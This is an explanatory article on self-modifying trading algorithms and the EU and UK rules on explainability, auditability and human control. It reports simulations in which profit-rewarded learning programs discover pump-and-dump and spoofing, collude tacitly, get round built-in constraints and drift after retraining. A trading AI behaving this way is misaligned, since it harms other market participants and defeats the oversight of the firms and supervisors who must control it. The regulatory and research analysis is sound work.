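# Explainability, auditability and human control rules for self-modifying trading algorithms

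## What a self-modifying trading algorithm is

A self-modifying trading algorithm is a computer program that decides at least one parameter of an order to buy or sell a financial instrument, such as its timing, price or quantity. Its behaviour changes through retraining, continued learning or automatic rewriting of its code, without a person writing each change. Regulators require firms that trade by algorithm to test, limit and keep records of their programs, and to be able to stop them. These duties are not straightforward to apply to a program whose behaviour changes from one month to the next. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding paper from the EU's markets authority, points out that the two main European texts, the MiFID II directive and the detailed regulation under it, RTS 6, do not specifically address artificial intelligence (AI).

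"Self-learning", "self-updating" and "self-programming" mean much the same as "self-modifying", although "self-programming" fits best where software rewrites code. The idea dates back to at least 2014, when *March of the algorithms raises issues* (Bullock, 2014) contrasted statistical software primed to pick up market cues with algorithms that "teach themselves tactics". *Artificial intelligence and the future of financial regulation* quotes the British regulator Martin Wheatley on a future in which "learning algorithms and self-improving artificial intelligence" would make the main decisions in electronic markets.

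### Orders, order books and the programs that trade

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often with a limit on the price. An exchange keeps unfilled orders in an order book, sorted by price. If the highest buy order (the best bid) for a share is at €10.00 and the lowest sell order (the best ask) is at €10.02, the spread is two cents and the midpoint is €10.01. A market maker is a firm that keeps both a bid and an ask in the book. It earns the spread when others sell to it at €10.00 and buy from it at €10.02. It loses money when the price moves before it can adjust its orders, so a slightly better forecast of the price over the next second is worth a great deal to it.

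Some trading programs only carry out someone else's investment decision. A pension fund that wants to buy 100,000 shares, for example, may use an execution algorithm to split the order into small pieces and spread them over the day so as not to drive up the price. Other programs also make the investment decision. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a 2023 study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, uses "trading algorithm" only for programs that make the investment decision. European law uses a broader definition. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading includes any program that determines whether to start an order, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage the order afterwards. This includes programs that split up large orders, and it applies even if a trader must approve each order before it is sent. A program that only picks the venue is not covered, nor is one that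 only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm then executes the trade.

High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading in which a firm processes signals and sends orders at extreme speed, whether or not its programs learn.

### How a trading algorithm learns

Machine learning covers programs that use data to get better at a task. Two kinds matter most for trading.

Supervised learning fits a model to past examples for which the firm already knows the right answer. Suppose a firm wants to forecast whether the midpoint of a share will be higher one second from now. It collects a large number of past moments, describes each by a few measurable quantities (features), and notes what the price did next. Training adjusts a weight for each feature until the forecasts match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Take two features: x₁, the surplus of waiting buy orders over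 sell orders, and x₂, the recent price trend. A logistic regression, one of the simplest models of this type, gives the probability of a rise as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Suppose training produced the weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and the market now shows x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.1. The weighted sum is 0.5 and p is 0.62, so an algorithm that buys whenever p exceeds 0.5 will buy. A week later the firm retrains the model on newer data, in which the surplus of buy orders was a weaker predictor, and w₁ falls to 0.5. For the same market values, the sum is now −0.1 and p is 0.48, so the algorithm does not buy, even though nobody has edited its code.

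In reinforcement learning there are no right answers to copy. The program tries out actions, in a simulator or in the real market, and learns which of them earn the most reward, for instance profit. The AFM gives the example of a market maker that must choose the price level in the book for its next bid. One simple method keeps an estimate Q of what each action earns in each state of the market, and after every attempt moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward r that actually came in:

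new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a bid at the fifth-best level has an estimate of €2.00, a trade there then earns €6.00 and α is 0.1, the estimate rises to €2.40. If the estimate for the fourth-best level is €2.30, the algorithm will now prefer the fifth the next time the market looks the same. Practical methods also count rewards that arrive later and occasionally try actions that look worse. The programmer supplied the list of levels and defined the reward, but did not choose the level. Because the program makes that choice itself, the AFM worries that such a program might learn to manipulate the market.

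### Implicit and explicit use of a learned model

The learned model can occupy very different places in a trading algorithm. In what the AFM terms an implicitly machine-learning-based algorithm, a model supplies a value, such as a price forecast, and rules written by a person turn that value into an order:

```
p_rise = model.forecast(market)
if p_rise > 0.5 and position < 1000:
    buy(quantity = 100, price = best_ask)
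```

In an explicit one, the model selects the action:

```
options = [bid_level_1, ..., bid_level_10, cancel, wait]
action  = model.best_action(market, options)
send(action)
```

Anyone who reads the first program can see that it buys only 100 shares at a time, at the best ask, and stops once it holds 1,000. The second program has limits too, because the list is finite, but no line of it shows when the algorithm will bid or cancel.

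It is debatable how fundamental this difference is. In the implicit program, the forecast largely determines the trade, and the logistic regression above reversed its trade without any change to the rule around it. The AFM concedes in a footnote that one could regard the decision logic of such an algorithm as fundamentally different from that of a hand-written one, but assumes for its study that it is not. The distinction also affects what firms report. The AFM found that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading, yet agree that its algorithms use a price or volatility estimate from a learned model.

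Neither form is inherently self-modifying. A firm can train an explicit algorithm in a simulator and then run it unchanged for a year, or it can refit an implicit algorithm's weights every night.

### How much a person still decides

Self-modification comes in degrees, and a useful way to order them is by what remains for a person to decide.

| Kind of change | What changes | What a person typically still decides |
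|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The model's weights, at set times | When to retrain, on which data, and whether the new version goes live |
| Continuous recalibration | Weights or settings, during trading | The method and its bounds, but not each new value |
| Live reinforcement learning | The choice of action, in response to the results of the algorithm's own trades | The reward, the permitted actions and the outer limits |
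| Automatic rewriting of code | The rules themselves | The goal, and the tests that a new version must pass |

Scheduled retraining provides a natural point for a check, because the old and new versions exist side by side. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.

Some trading algorithms recalibrate continuously. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of market participants, describes an illustrative currency dealer whose models for forecasting prices, measuring risk and estimating trading costs all update on live data. Each adjustment may be trivial, but the danger is drift, a gradual change in what the algorithm does. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

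Live reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop because the algorithm learns from data that its own trades help produce. In another FMSB scenario, two corporate bond dealers each run a program that adjusts its spreads, order sizes and quotes based on its own results, with limited human input. One of these programs might mistake its own effect on prices for a signal and trade faster in response.

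Automatic rewriting can change the most, including the fixed rules around a model, which the other kinds leave alone. In one arrangement, an AI system drafts new versions of a strategy and a testing program selects among them. This ranking is only rough, because a firm whose staff read and approve every machine-written version keeps more control than one whose model weights change all day unattended.

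### Interpretability, explainability and auditability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a model's workings directly. Explainability is the ability to give a person adequate reasons for a model's output, using a separate method if necessary. *Behind the Curtain* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2020) notes that many writers treat the two words as synonyms. The difference matters in trading because firms can often give some reasons for a model's output even when nobody can follow its workings directly.

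A regression with two features is interpretable because the weights show what drove the forecast. But even a simple technique can be hard to interpret when it uses many features. The models the AFM examined often had hundreds or thousands of features, many of them combinations such as price trend multiplied by order-book imbalance. If imbalance appears in ten such combinations, the effect of a change in imbalance is hard to see, even when the formula is a plain weighted sum.

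An algorithm is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct from records what it did, which version did it, and who approved that version. This depends more on the firm's record-keeping than on the model. If the two-feature regression refits its weights every minute and overwrites the old ones, it remains interpretable at any instant, but an investigator cannot establish a month later why it bought at 10:03. A firm that has stored every version of an opaque neural network, together with its inputs, can at least rerun the decision.

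### How common these algorithms are

Published surveys mostly count uses of AI, or algorithms with a learned component. The prevalence of self-modification has to be inferred from those figures.

The most detailed evidence on what these programs contain comes from 2022, when the AFM surveyed and interviewed a sample of Dutch firms that trade at high frequency for their own account. Between 80% and 100% of these firms' equity and futures algorithms had a learned component. Most were of the implicit kind, in which a supervised model forecast a price and hard-coded rules handled the other steps. The firms already retrained their models in some form by regularly updating the weights. None used reinforcement learning, though most thought it might become promising. The sample was small, and the AFM cautions that it does not represent high-frequency trading in general. A June 2024 presentation on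 AI in securities markets still described self-updating methods such as reinforcement learning as "rare in practice" (Bagattini, 2024).

The regulator's next survey was much broader. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (April 2026) covers 323 institutions that responded in the first half of 2025. Of these, 53% used AI or planned to within a year. The share was 72% among proprietary traders, which trade with their own money. Of the 26 proprietary traders that used or planned to use AI, 65% reported using it to optimise the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predict prices. The 72% is a share of all responding firms with that type of licence, whereas the earlier figure was a share of algorithms at a few very fast firms, so the difference does not mean that learning algorithms have declined since 2022. Unlike the earlier survey, this one found reinforcement learning,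 at 13 institutions, or 29% of those using machine learning. The question was not limited to live trading, so at most 13 respondents let such a program trade.

Figures for the EU look far lower. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025 in which firms listed 836 uses of AI, only 10 of them in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Firms classified 5% of all uses as highly autonomous, with no human in the loop. The sample explains part of the gap, since Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 responses and the Netherlands, home of the firms in the 2022 study, supplied only eight. A single reported use may also cover many algorithms. A week before presenting these results, ESMA (2026) had said that its briefing addressed AI because of the technology's "extended use" in algorithmic trading. Code generation was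 among the main uses that firms reported, but the results do not show how much of that code reaches a trading system.

Practitioners describe the technology's role similarly but give no numbers. According to FMSB's February 2026 review, which draws on discussions with FMSB members, AI in trading is most commonly found in modules that feed a larger system, such as a volume forecast inside an execution algorithm. The members knew of no fully autonomous trading systems and no direct use of generative AI in trading. FMSB represents firms that would have to bear the cost of stricter rules, and the review's reinforcement-learning scenarios are illustrations, not evidence of adoption.

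The newest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October. It found that 86% of UK financial firms used AI, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had found 75%, up from 58% in 2022. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* article, reports that about 80% of respondents to the 2026 survey had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. It adds that only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and that JPMorgan,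 Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. That presumably refers to agents, since a learned forecast inside an ordinary trading algorithm can trigger an order without anyone at the firm thinking of it as a decision by AI.

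## Why regulators want people to keep control

Few financial firms let AI decide trades on its own. Regulators want people to stay in charge as more trading programs learn, for five main reasons. A program rewarded for profit may learn to manipulate the market. Several learning programs may avoid competing with each other, as members of a cartel do. Many programs may react to a shock the same way at the same time. A self-modifying algorithm may drift from the version the firm approved. Finally, when a trade harms someone, somebody must be held responsible.

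Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave an early version of the argument in his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?* He warned that trading programs built on deep neural networks could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could diverge from the public good. In April 2025 the committee added that such a program might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study, gives a fuller account and covers all five concerns. The strength of the evidence for these concerns varies widely, and most of the experiments took place in simulated markets.

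### How a reward for profit can teach manipulation

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) describes an early experiment with a genetic algorithm, a method that keeps the best of many candidate solutions, recombines them and makes random changes. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta scored each list by its profit in a simulated market with 900 other traders. Testing 10,000 candidates in each of 1,500 generations took 15 million simulated runs.

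The winning list began with heavy buying, which pushed the price up. Some of the simulated traders followed trends, so they kept buying and the price kept rising. The program then sold to them at a profit. Nobody had programmed this strategy, which is known as a "pump and dump". In a control experiment, Mizuta fixed the market prices in advance so that the program's trades could not move them. The program then bought when the price was below the share's underlying value.

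The result shows that such learning is possible, but not that it is likely. Mizuta ran the experiment once, and the other traders behaved identically in every run of the simulation unless the program's trades affected them, so the winner was a script fitted to one market. The other traders were also easy to exploit because they could give the recent trend a weight of up to 100, against at most 1 for the share's underlying value. The control experiment is arguably more useful to a firm. Backtesting, the usual way to test a strategy, replays past prices that do not respond to the program's orders. A program that learns only from backtesting therefore cannot discover that moving the price is profitable, although one that learns from live trading can.

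Spoofing is a different kind of manipulation. A trader places orders in order to give a false impression of supply or demand, and usually cancels them before they fill. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a paper from 2023, worked out when a learning algorithm would find this profitable. They begin with the imbalance of the order book:

imbalance = (volume at best bid − volume at best ask) / (volume at best bid + volume at best ask)

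With 2,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is zero. If someone adds a bid for 4,000 shares, it rises to (6,000 − 2,000) / 8,000 = 0.5. Cartea and his co-authors class a book as buy-heavy when the imbalance exceeds one third. Other traders who see a buy-heavy book expect the price to rise and hurry to buy at the ask, so sell orders waiting there fill sooner. Using Nasdaq data from April 2023, the researchers estimated that a small sell order in Cisco shares, placed at the back of the queue, had a 10% chance of filling within five seconds in a neutral book and an 18% chance in a buy-heavy one.

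Rewarding a trading program only for profit can teach it to spoof. Suppose a program holds 200 shares. The best bid is €10.00, the best ask is €10.02, and the program acts twice, five seconds apart. Its profit is measured against the midpoint of €10.01, so it earns €1 whenever it buys 100 shares at the bid or sells 100 at the ask. Any bid, small or large, has a 10% chance of filling in a neutral order book, and at most 100 shares of a large bid fill before the program cancels it.

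| First action | Second action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 100 shares in a neutral book | Offer 100 shares in a neutral book | 10% × €1 + 10% × €1 = €0.20 |
| Place a very large bid, then cancel it | Offer 100 shares in the buy-heavy book that results | 10% × €1 + 18% × €1 = €0.28 |

The second plan is a worse way to sell the shares because the program may end up buying more of them, but it scores higher because the reward counts only money. A reinforcement-learning program that tries both plans often enough will learn to assign a higher value to the large bid, since its estimate for the bid includes the reward from the action that follows. Each action is harmless by itself, and the program can learn this plan without having a permitted action called "spoof". The firm can make the first plan score higher by deducting more than €0.80 from the reward each time the large bid fills.

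The full model works in much the same way, with a penalty that grows with the square of the program's holdings. Cartea and colleagues derived the best possible strategy, which any successful learning method should eventually reach, rather than studying one particular algorithm. They proved that for some sizes of the penalty, this strategy includes spoofing if sell orders fill more readily than buy orders in a buy-heavy book and buy orders fill more readily than sell orders in a sell-heavy book. Both conditions held for all six Nasdaq stocks they tested, at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second. Spoofing becomes unprofitable if the penalty for holding shares is high enough or the spread is very narrow.

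The main version of the model assumes that a large order always tilts the book. Without this assumption, the conditions still held for most of the stocks even if the large order failed 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the stock. For Cisco and Intel, they held only up to failure rates of 4% to 20%, so the example above works only if the large order nearly always tilts the book. The study did not look for real algorithms that spoof, so its data show an opportunity for spoofing but not actual misconduct.

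For some stocks, including Amazon, the best strategy benefits when the large order fills, because the program can quickly resell the shares in the tilted book. In slides for *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2024), the same researchers treat this as a separate form of manipulation and no longer call it spoofing. A monitoring system that only searches for cancelled orders could miss it.

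A newer experiment, *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026), tests learning from limited data. It simulates a market in which large orders move the price less per share than small ones. An order for v shares moves the price permanently by an amount proportional to v^0.1. Twenty one-share purchases therefore raise the price by 20 units, while a single sale of 20 shares lowers it by only about 1.35. A trader can profit by buying gradually and selling all at once if the trades are small enough to keep their immediate costs low.

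The program traded over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares. After 500 practice rounds, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last. In 1,000 new simulations, this strategy made a small but statistically significant profit at low and medium volatility. At medium volatility, it did better than a method that was given the correct formula for the market but had to estimate its parameters, even when that method had ten times as much data. But at a volatility matched to Microsoft shares in April 2018, no method made a significant profit.

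The published reward formula is also a problem because it credits the program for buying, regardless of what happens to the price afterwards. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the program traded in the opposite direction. The rules force the program to sell at the end, so part of the manipulation it seemed to discover was probably built into the set-up.

Industry accepts that the danger exists in principle. FMSB writes that a program trained to get the best execution might discover that placing and quickly cancelling large orders on the opposite side of the book affects its chance of a fill. It recommends separate controls that detect prohibited patterns. The AFM doubts that built-in constraints are enough, because a program may find ways around them and later training may weaken them. It wants firms to be able to show that their safeguards still work after each retraining.

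### Collusion without an agreement

Collusion usually means that competitors secretly agree not to compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, examined whether trading programs could get the same result without an agreement. They worked out in theory when well-informed traders could sustain collusion, then replaced those traders with reinforcement-learning programs. In discussion slides for the paper, Yang (2025) describes the programs as Q-learners, which keep an estimate of what each action earns, in a repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game.

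In Kyle's game, informed traders know something about an asset's true value, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The price responds to the total of all orders, so informed traders who trade heavily reveal what they know and move the price against themselves. They would earn more as a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain by trading more than the others. Dou and colleagues found that the programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent", and identified two separate mechanisms.

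One way trading programs can learn to hold back without communicating is through a punishment strategy triggered by prices. Suppose two programs each earn €10 a round while both trade cautiously. If one trades aggressively, it earns €14 that round, but the price moves unusually far. The other program has learned to respond to such a move by trading aggressively too, and both then earn €6 a round. After three rounds, the program that first traded aggressively has earned 14 + 6 + 6 = €26, instead of the €30 it would have earned if both had stayed cautious. Both programs can learn from this that cautious trading earns more. The mechanism needs a fairly quiet market, because if noise traders often cause large price moves, a program cannot tell a rival's aggression from chance. Dou and colleagues found price-trigger strategies where noise trading posed little risk and many investors paid little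 attention to information about the asset's value.

Elsewhere, the cause was a flaw in the learning process that the researchers call over-pruning bias, in which a program abandons an action too soon after bad luck. Suppose aggressive trading earns €3 on average and cautious trading €2, and the program's estimates match. Then a random price move turns one aggressive trade into a loss of €17. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for aggressive trading falls to 3 + 0.1 × (−17 − 3) = €1. The program now favours cautious trading, so it seldom gets the aggressive trading results that would correct the estimate. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because a program that overestimates an action keeps using it, and the results soon correct the error. Profits also vary more on larger trades, so the bias mostly steers programs away from them.

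A single program with this bias would only miss out on profit, but when all the programs have it, they all trade cautiously and all gain. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, refers to "homogenized learning biases". This second mechanism is awkward for supervisors because the programs do not threaten or punish one another, so an investigator looking for a strategy of retaliation would not find one.

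In an opinion article, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which he counts 322 times in 44 pages, variants included. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. His point about the language is fair and matters for whether anyone has broken the law, but it does not change the finding that the programs earned more than competition would allow. The AFM uses the term "tacit collusion" for such cases and is mainly concerned that it widens spreads, raises trading costs and makes prices less accurate. It adds that the market may look stable in the meantime, so a supervisor could not treat calm trading as a sign that nothing is wrong.

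FMSB maintains that the risk is in principle no different from that of collusion between two human traders, or between two firms with highly automated strategies. This argument holds reasonably well for the punishment strategy, which people can also learn. It is less convincing for over-pruning, where the result depends on many traders making the same error in the same direction. Firms that use similar learning methods are more likely to do that than people with different experience.

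In a related simulation, Cartea and colleagues let two spoofing market makers learn in the same market. When both continued to learn while trading, they learned to coordinate, and their large orders seldom cancelled each other out. In one set of runs with Cisco's figures and one-second steps, both started with the same holdings. One program averaged 13 spoofing sequences in 50 steps, while the other averaged none because it had learned to benefit from the first program's orders. All of these results come from simulations with few participants. A real market has many more competitors, and new ones can enter if profits are high.

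### Many programs reacting at once

Market makers can destabilize a market together even if none of them manipulates or colludes. For example, ten market makers might each bid for 1,000 shares and withdraw when their models forecast too much volatility. If the models differ, a moderate shock might drive out three of them and leave bids for 7,000 shares. If all ten firms trained similar models on similar data, the same shock could drive out all ten. Sellers would then find no buyers, the price would fall further, and the fall would raise the next volatility forecast.

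The AFM sees several reasons to expect such similarity. Fast traders look for the same short-term signals, and many models take in the same news and social media. The computing power and data needed for advanced models may also concentrate trading in a few large firms. A crisis makes the problem worse because it differs from the past data on which firms trained and checked their models.

The AFM's main example is from April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. Shares gained and then lost trillions of dollars in value before the White House denied the story. The AFM considers this a feedback loop in which trading models reacted to an unverified report. But it gives no figures on how much of the trading came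 from learning algorithms, and people who believed the news also had good reason to buy. The episode is better evidence of how fast markets react to false news than of any danger specific to self-modifying programs.

FMSB accepts that synchronised programs could amplify price moves but regards the present risk to the whole system as limited. Its members know of no fully autonomous systems, so it reasons that separate limits and human supervisors still constrain the models' trading. It also points out that flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes, happened without AI. The best-known trading accidents did not involve learning programs either. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 came from faulty software, and Citigroup's in 2022 began with a trader's mistake.

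FMSB's reassurance partly supports the regulators' position, because it depends on people continuing to supervise. But supervision inside each firm is a limited safeguard against correlated behaviour. A trader who sees volatility rise and withdraws the firm's orders is acting sensibly, but if ten traders do so together, the market still has no buyers. The AFM therefore suggests that supervisors look at how models interact as well as at each model separately. It recommends testing models for synchronised reactions and has opened a debate on whether authorities need new powers to act when those interactions disrupt a market.

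### Drift away from what was approved

Approval applies to the behaviour a firm has tested. A conventional program normally keeps that behaviour until somebody edits the code. A self-modifying algorithm can drift from it, and the AFM names new data, changed market conditions and feedback from the algorithm's own trades as causes.

The spoofing example shows how a gradual change can have a sudden effect. Suppose the firm deducts €0.50 from the reward whenever the large bid fills. When the firm approves the algorithm, an offer in a buy-heavy book has a 13% chance of filling. Spoofing is worth 10% × €0.50 + 13% × €1 = €0.18, less than the €0.20 from two ordinary offers, and the algorithm passes its tests. Over the following months, other traders react more strongly to the imbalance, which raises the chance to 18% and the value of spoofing to €0.23. After its next retraining, the algorithm starts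 to spoof, although nobody has changed the code, the reward or the penalty.

This type of drift follows from the mathematics of learning, so it needs little experimental proof, but how often it leads to harmful trading is unclear. The AFM gives no case of a trading algorithm that drifted into market abuse, and some of the research it cites on failed safeguards concerns language models, which are a different kind of system. The risk is also lower for a forecast inside a fixed program than for a program that chooses its own actions. A price forecast may get worse over time, but it cannot place a misleading order unless the surrounding rules allow it.

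FMSB considers existing methods adequate for most current uses. A firm can compare a forecast with the later price even if nobody can say which inputs produced the forecast, and fixed limits on price, size and position cap the damage from a bad one. These controls work well for mistakes that lose money, but less well for spoofing or tacit collusion, where worse conduct improves the algorithm's results. In those cases a person has to judge how the profit arose, and a good trading record may itself be a reason to investigate.

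### Someone to answer for a trade

A program cannot pay compensation, lose a licence or explain itself to a court. Mizuta introduces his experiment by citing a legal scholar's view that, under US rules, the builder of a program might escape responsibility if the program manipulated a market without the builder intending it. If so, the manipulation could distort prices and nobody would be held responsible. But the AFM says the firms it supervises remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology.

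The AFM would extend the principle to AI agents, should they ever trade with one another. Every agent able to send, change or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", and any agent it creates should inherit its regulatory status. The AFM describes this as preparation for a hypothetical future. It reports that fully autonomous trading by agents is not widespread and that brokers and exchanges currently stop agents from entering the market directly.

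The sponsor could be a company, so this rule alone would not identify a person. The industry's proposal is more specific. FMSB wants each market-making agent to have a code owner and a business owner who oversees its use and risk, as firms should have for other highly automated systems. It adds that these people need the means to do the job, including alerts, ways to intervene and enough information to act in time.

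Firms also have practical reasons to keep people in control. As models become more complex, it may be impossible to trace an output back to particular inputs, so firms rely more on people and separate controls to catch problems. Clients may also challenge a firm's decisions. In one FMSB example, a dealer uses AI to search emails, phone calls and past trades for information about a client who has asked for a price. The system detects that the client has been trading less and recommends a worse price. If the client complains, the dealer may not be able to explain the decision or show that it treated similar clients alike.

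Putting a person in the process does not guarantee good judgement. In the same illustration, the salesperson may come to trust the system's summaries without thinking about them, as people also do with simpler tools. FMSB therefore says that staff must understand what the model is for and where it fails, and that responsibility for a wrong decision "cannot lie solely with a model".

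## Working out which rules apply and how binding they are

A firm's duties for a self-modifying algorithm depend on whether the firm engages in algorithmic trading, which company is responsible, where that company trades, whether it is a bank, and whether an AI law also applies. It makes sense to settle these questions in this order because a firm that does not engage in algorithmic trading falls outside most of the other rules.

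The relevant texts also differ in legal force. A firm that breaks a statute or a binding rule can be punished for that alone. Guidance explains how a supervisor understands a rule. A firm that departs from it commits no offence, but may have to show that it meets the rule in some other way. A consultation has no force until the authority adopts a final text. Official papers often mix binding and non-binding material. For example, the ESMA briefing of February 2026 restates the binding duty in RTS 6 to produce an annual validation report, then adds non-binding advice that supervisors check how firms take account of AI in that exercise.

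Suppose an Amsterdam firm trades shares with its own money, using an algorithm that an American software company supplies and retrains every night. The firm trades directly in Amsterdam, through a subsidiary in London, and through a US broker in New York. Different rules apply in each place, and none of them binds the software company directly.

### Whether it is algorithmic trading

ESMA treats a firm as trading by algorithm even if a trader approves every order. MiFID II leaves some room for doubt, because its definition requires "limited or no human intervention". ESMA answers that the program still determined the price or the quantity, even if a trader approved it. It also notes that the directive excludes systems that process orders without determining any trading parameters, and infers that a firm escapes the definition only if people determine all those parameters. On this view, the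 Amsterdam firm is trading by algorithm even if its model only proposes buying 500 shares at €10.01 and a trader presses "send".

This reading has support in binding law. Article 18 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which the briefing cites, treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A firm could object that the reading gives the word "limited" little effect and that a non-binding briefing cannot amend a directive, but it would still be taking a considerable risk if it relied on its traders' approval to stay out of scope.

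Article 18 refers to decisions made according to "pre-determined parameters", a phrase that suits self-modifying algorithms badly. A firm would have only a weak argument that weights refitted overnight are not pre-determined, because the directive's own definition has no such condition and accepting the argument would exempt the least predictable programs.

The definition also covers models that never send an order. ESMA includes machine-learning strategies that play no part in execution but influence how an algorithm sets an order's parameters. A firm therefore cannot take a volatility forecast out of scope by running it as separate software if the forecast helps another program set prices. ESMA's other examples include automated portfolio rebalancing, and Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* warns that even seemingly basic order processing could be caught.

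RTS 6 does not apply to a firm that does not trade by algorithm, but Article 16 of MiFID II still requires every investment firm to take reasonable steps to keep its services running without interruption. In ESMA's view, this means having controls against erroneous orders, such as limits on price and size.

### Which firm must comply

Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU provision on algorithmic trading, applies to investment firms and to banks that provide investment services by algorithm. Most of it also applies to exchange members that do not need authorisation as investment firms, such as an insurer or pension fund that trades directly on the exchange. It does not cover the company that wrote the software unless that company also trades.

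Under Article 4 of RTS 6, a firm that outsources or buys software for algorithmic trading remains fully responsible for meeting the requirements. ESMA applies this to third-party algorithms in general. The firm must understand and control how the algorithm is designed, tested and operated, and its contract must give it enough information to demonstrate compliance. The firm should also be able to suspend or end the trading without the provider's consent.

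A firm that uses a provider's system cannot verify compliance with some technical requirements itself, because only the provider can see inside the system. In those cases, ESMA allows the firm to rely on a contractual commitment from the provider that the system and its algorithms comply. If the provider breaks that commitment, the firm may be able to sue, but the regulator will still hold the firm responsible.

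Self-modification makes such contracts harder to write. The American company in the example changes the model every night, possibly without telling its customers. One of those changes might be material, which would oblige the Amsterdam firm to test the algorithm again. The firm therefore needs the contract either to require notice of each retraining or to let it stay on an older version until it has tested the new one. No EU rule requires either clause, but without one of them the firm would probably struggle to meet its own duties.

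The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten British principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Some of those that used third-party algorithms did not have a good technical understanding of how the provider had developed them, and users of such algorithms relied on the provider's simulation tests. The regulator does not report how many firms this involved, and ten firms are too few to show how common the weakness is.

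Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies handle the same order. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading too. RTS 6 then applies to both if both are investment firms. If the algorithm's operator is based outside the EU and not authorised there, the EU firm alone is responsible.

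A similar rule covers direct electronic access, in which a broker lets a client send orders to an exchange using the broker's trading code. Article 17(5) of MiFID II makes the broker responsible for ensuring that its clients comply. A client that is an authorised investment firm is also responsible in its own right. For other clients, the broker is solely responsible, so it needs a way to check how a client tests an algorithm that the broker may never have seen.

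### The European Union

MiFID II is a directive, so each member state writes it into national law, while RTS 6 is a regulation and applies directly. Article 17 of MiFID II sets the general duties, such as having effective risk controls and properly tested systems, and RTS 6 fills in the details. National authorities enforce both, so the Amsterdam firm answers to the AFM.

ESMA wrote its briefing mainly for national authorities. It describes the text as non-binding and not subject to "comply or explain", which requires national authorities to say whether they will follow a guideline and give reasons if they will not. ESMA nonetheless encourages authorities to use the briefing when they authorise firms, compare firms' practices and carry out on-site inspections, so a firm that ignores it will probably have to explain why.

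The text of RTS 6 has been more stable than the standards around it. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted changes to several technical standards under the EU's markets legislation, but none of them alters the duties in RTS 6. The changes concern transparency in derivatives trading, package orders and the data for a consolidated record of derivatives trades (Regulation Tomorrow, *European Commission adopts delegated regulation on transparency requirements under MiFIR*, 2026).

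In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger reform, not yet adopted, that would give ESMA direct supervision of significant trading venues. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision* (2025), it would also move the provisions on authorising and operating trading venues from MiFID II to MiFIR, a regulation that applies directly. CMS's *EU Capital Markets Integration Proposal* adds that the package amends MiFID II itself and was going to negotiations between the Parliament and the Council. Moving the venue provisions would not in itself change Article 17, which governs firms rather than venues. But negotiators can add amendments, so a firm should check the final text.

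### The United Kingdom

When the UK left the EU, it kept its own version of RTS 6. Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* notes that firms must also meet related provisions in the FCA Handbook, the regulator's rulebook. The London subsidiary in the example therefore has much the same duties as its Dutch parent, but under British law and a different supervisor. The ESMA briefing has no official status in the UK, although Macfarlanes suggests that British firms may find it useful context for similar rules.

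The nearest British counterpart is the FCA's 2025 review, which creates no new requirements and does not mention AI. Where it says firms "must" or "should" do something, it is referring to existing requirements or expectations. The FCA asked the ten firms for their latest self-assessments under RTS 6, their validation reports and supporting documents, then examined certain areas more closely. Most firms understood their obligations well, but some self-assessments omitted whole parts of RTS 6, including IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff.

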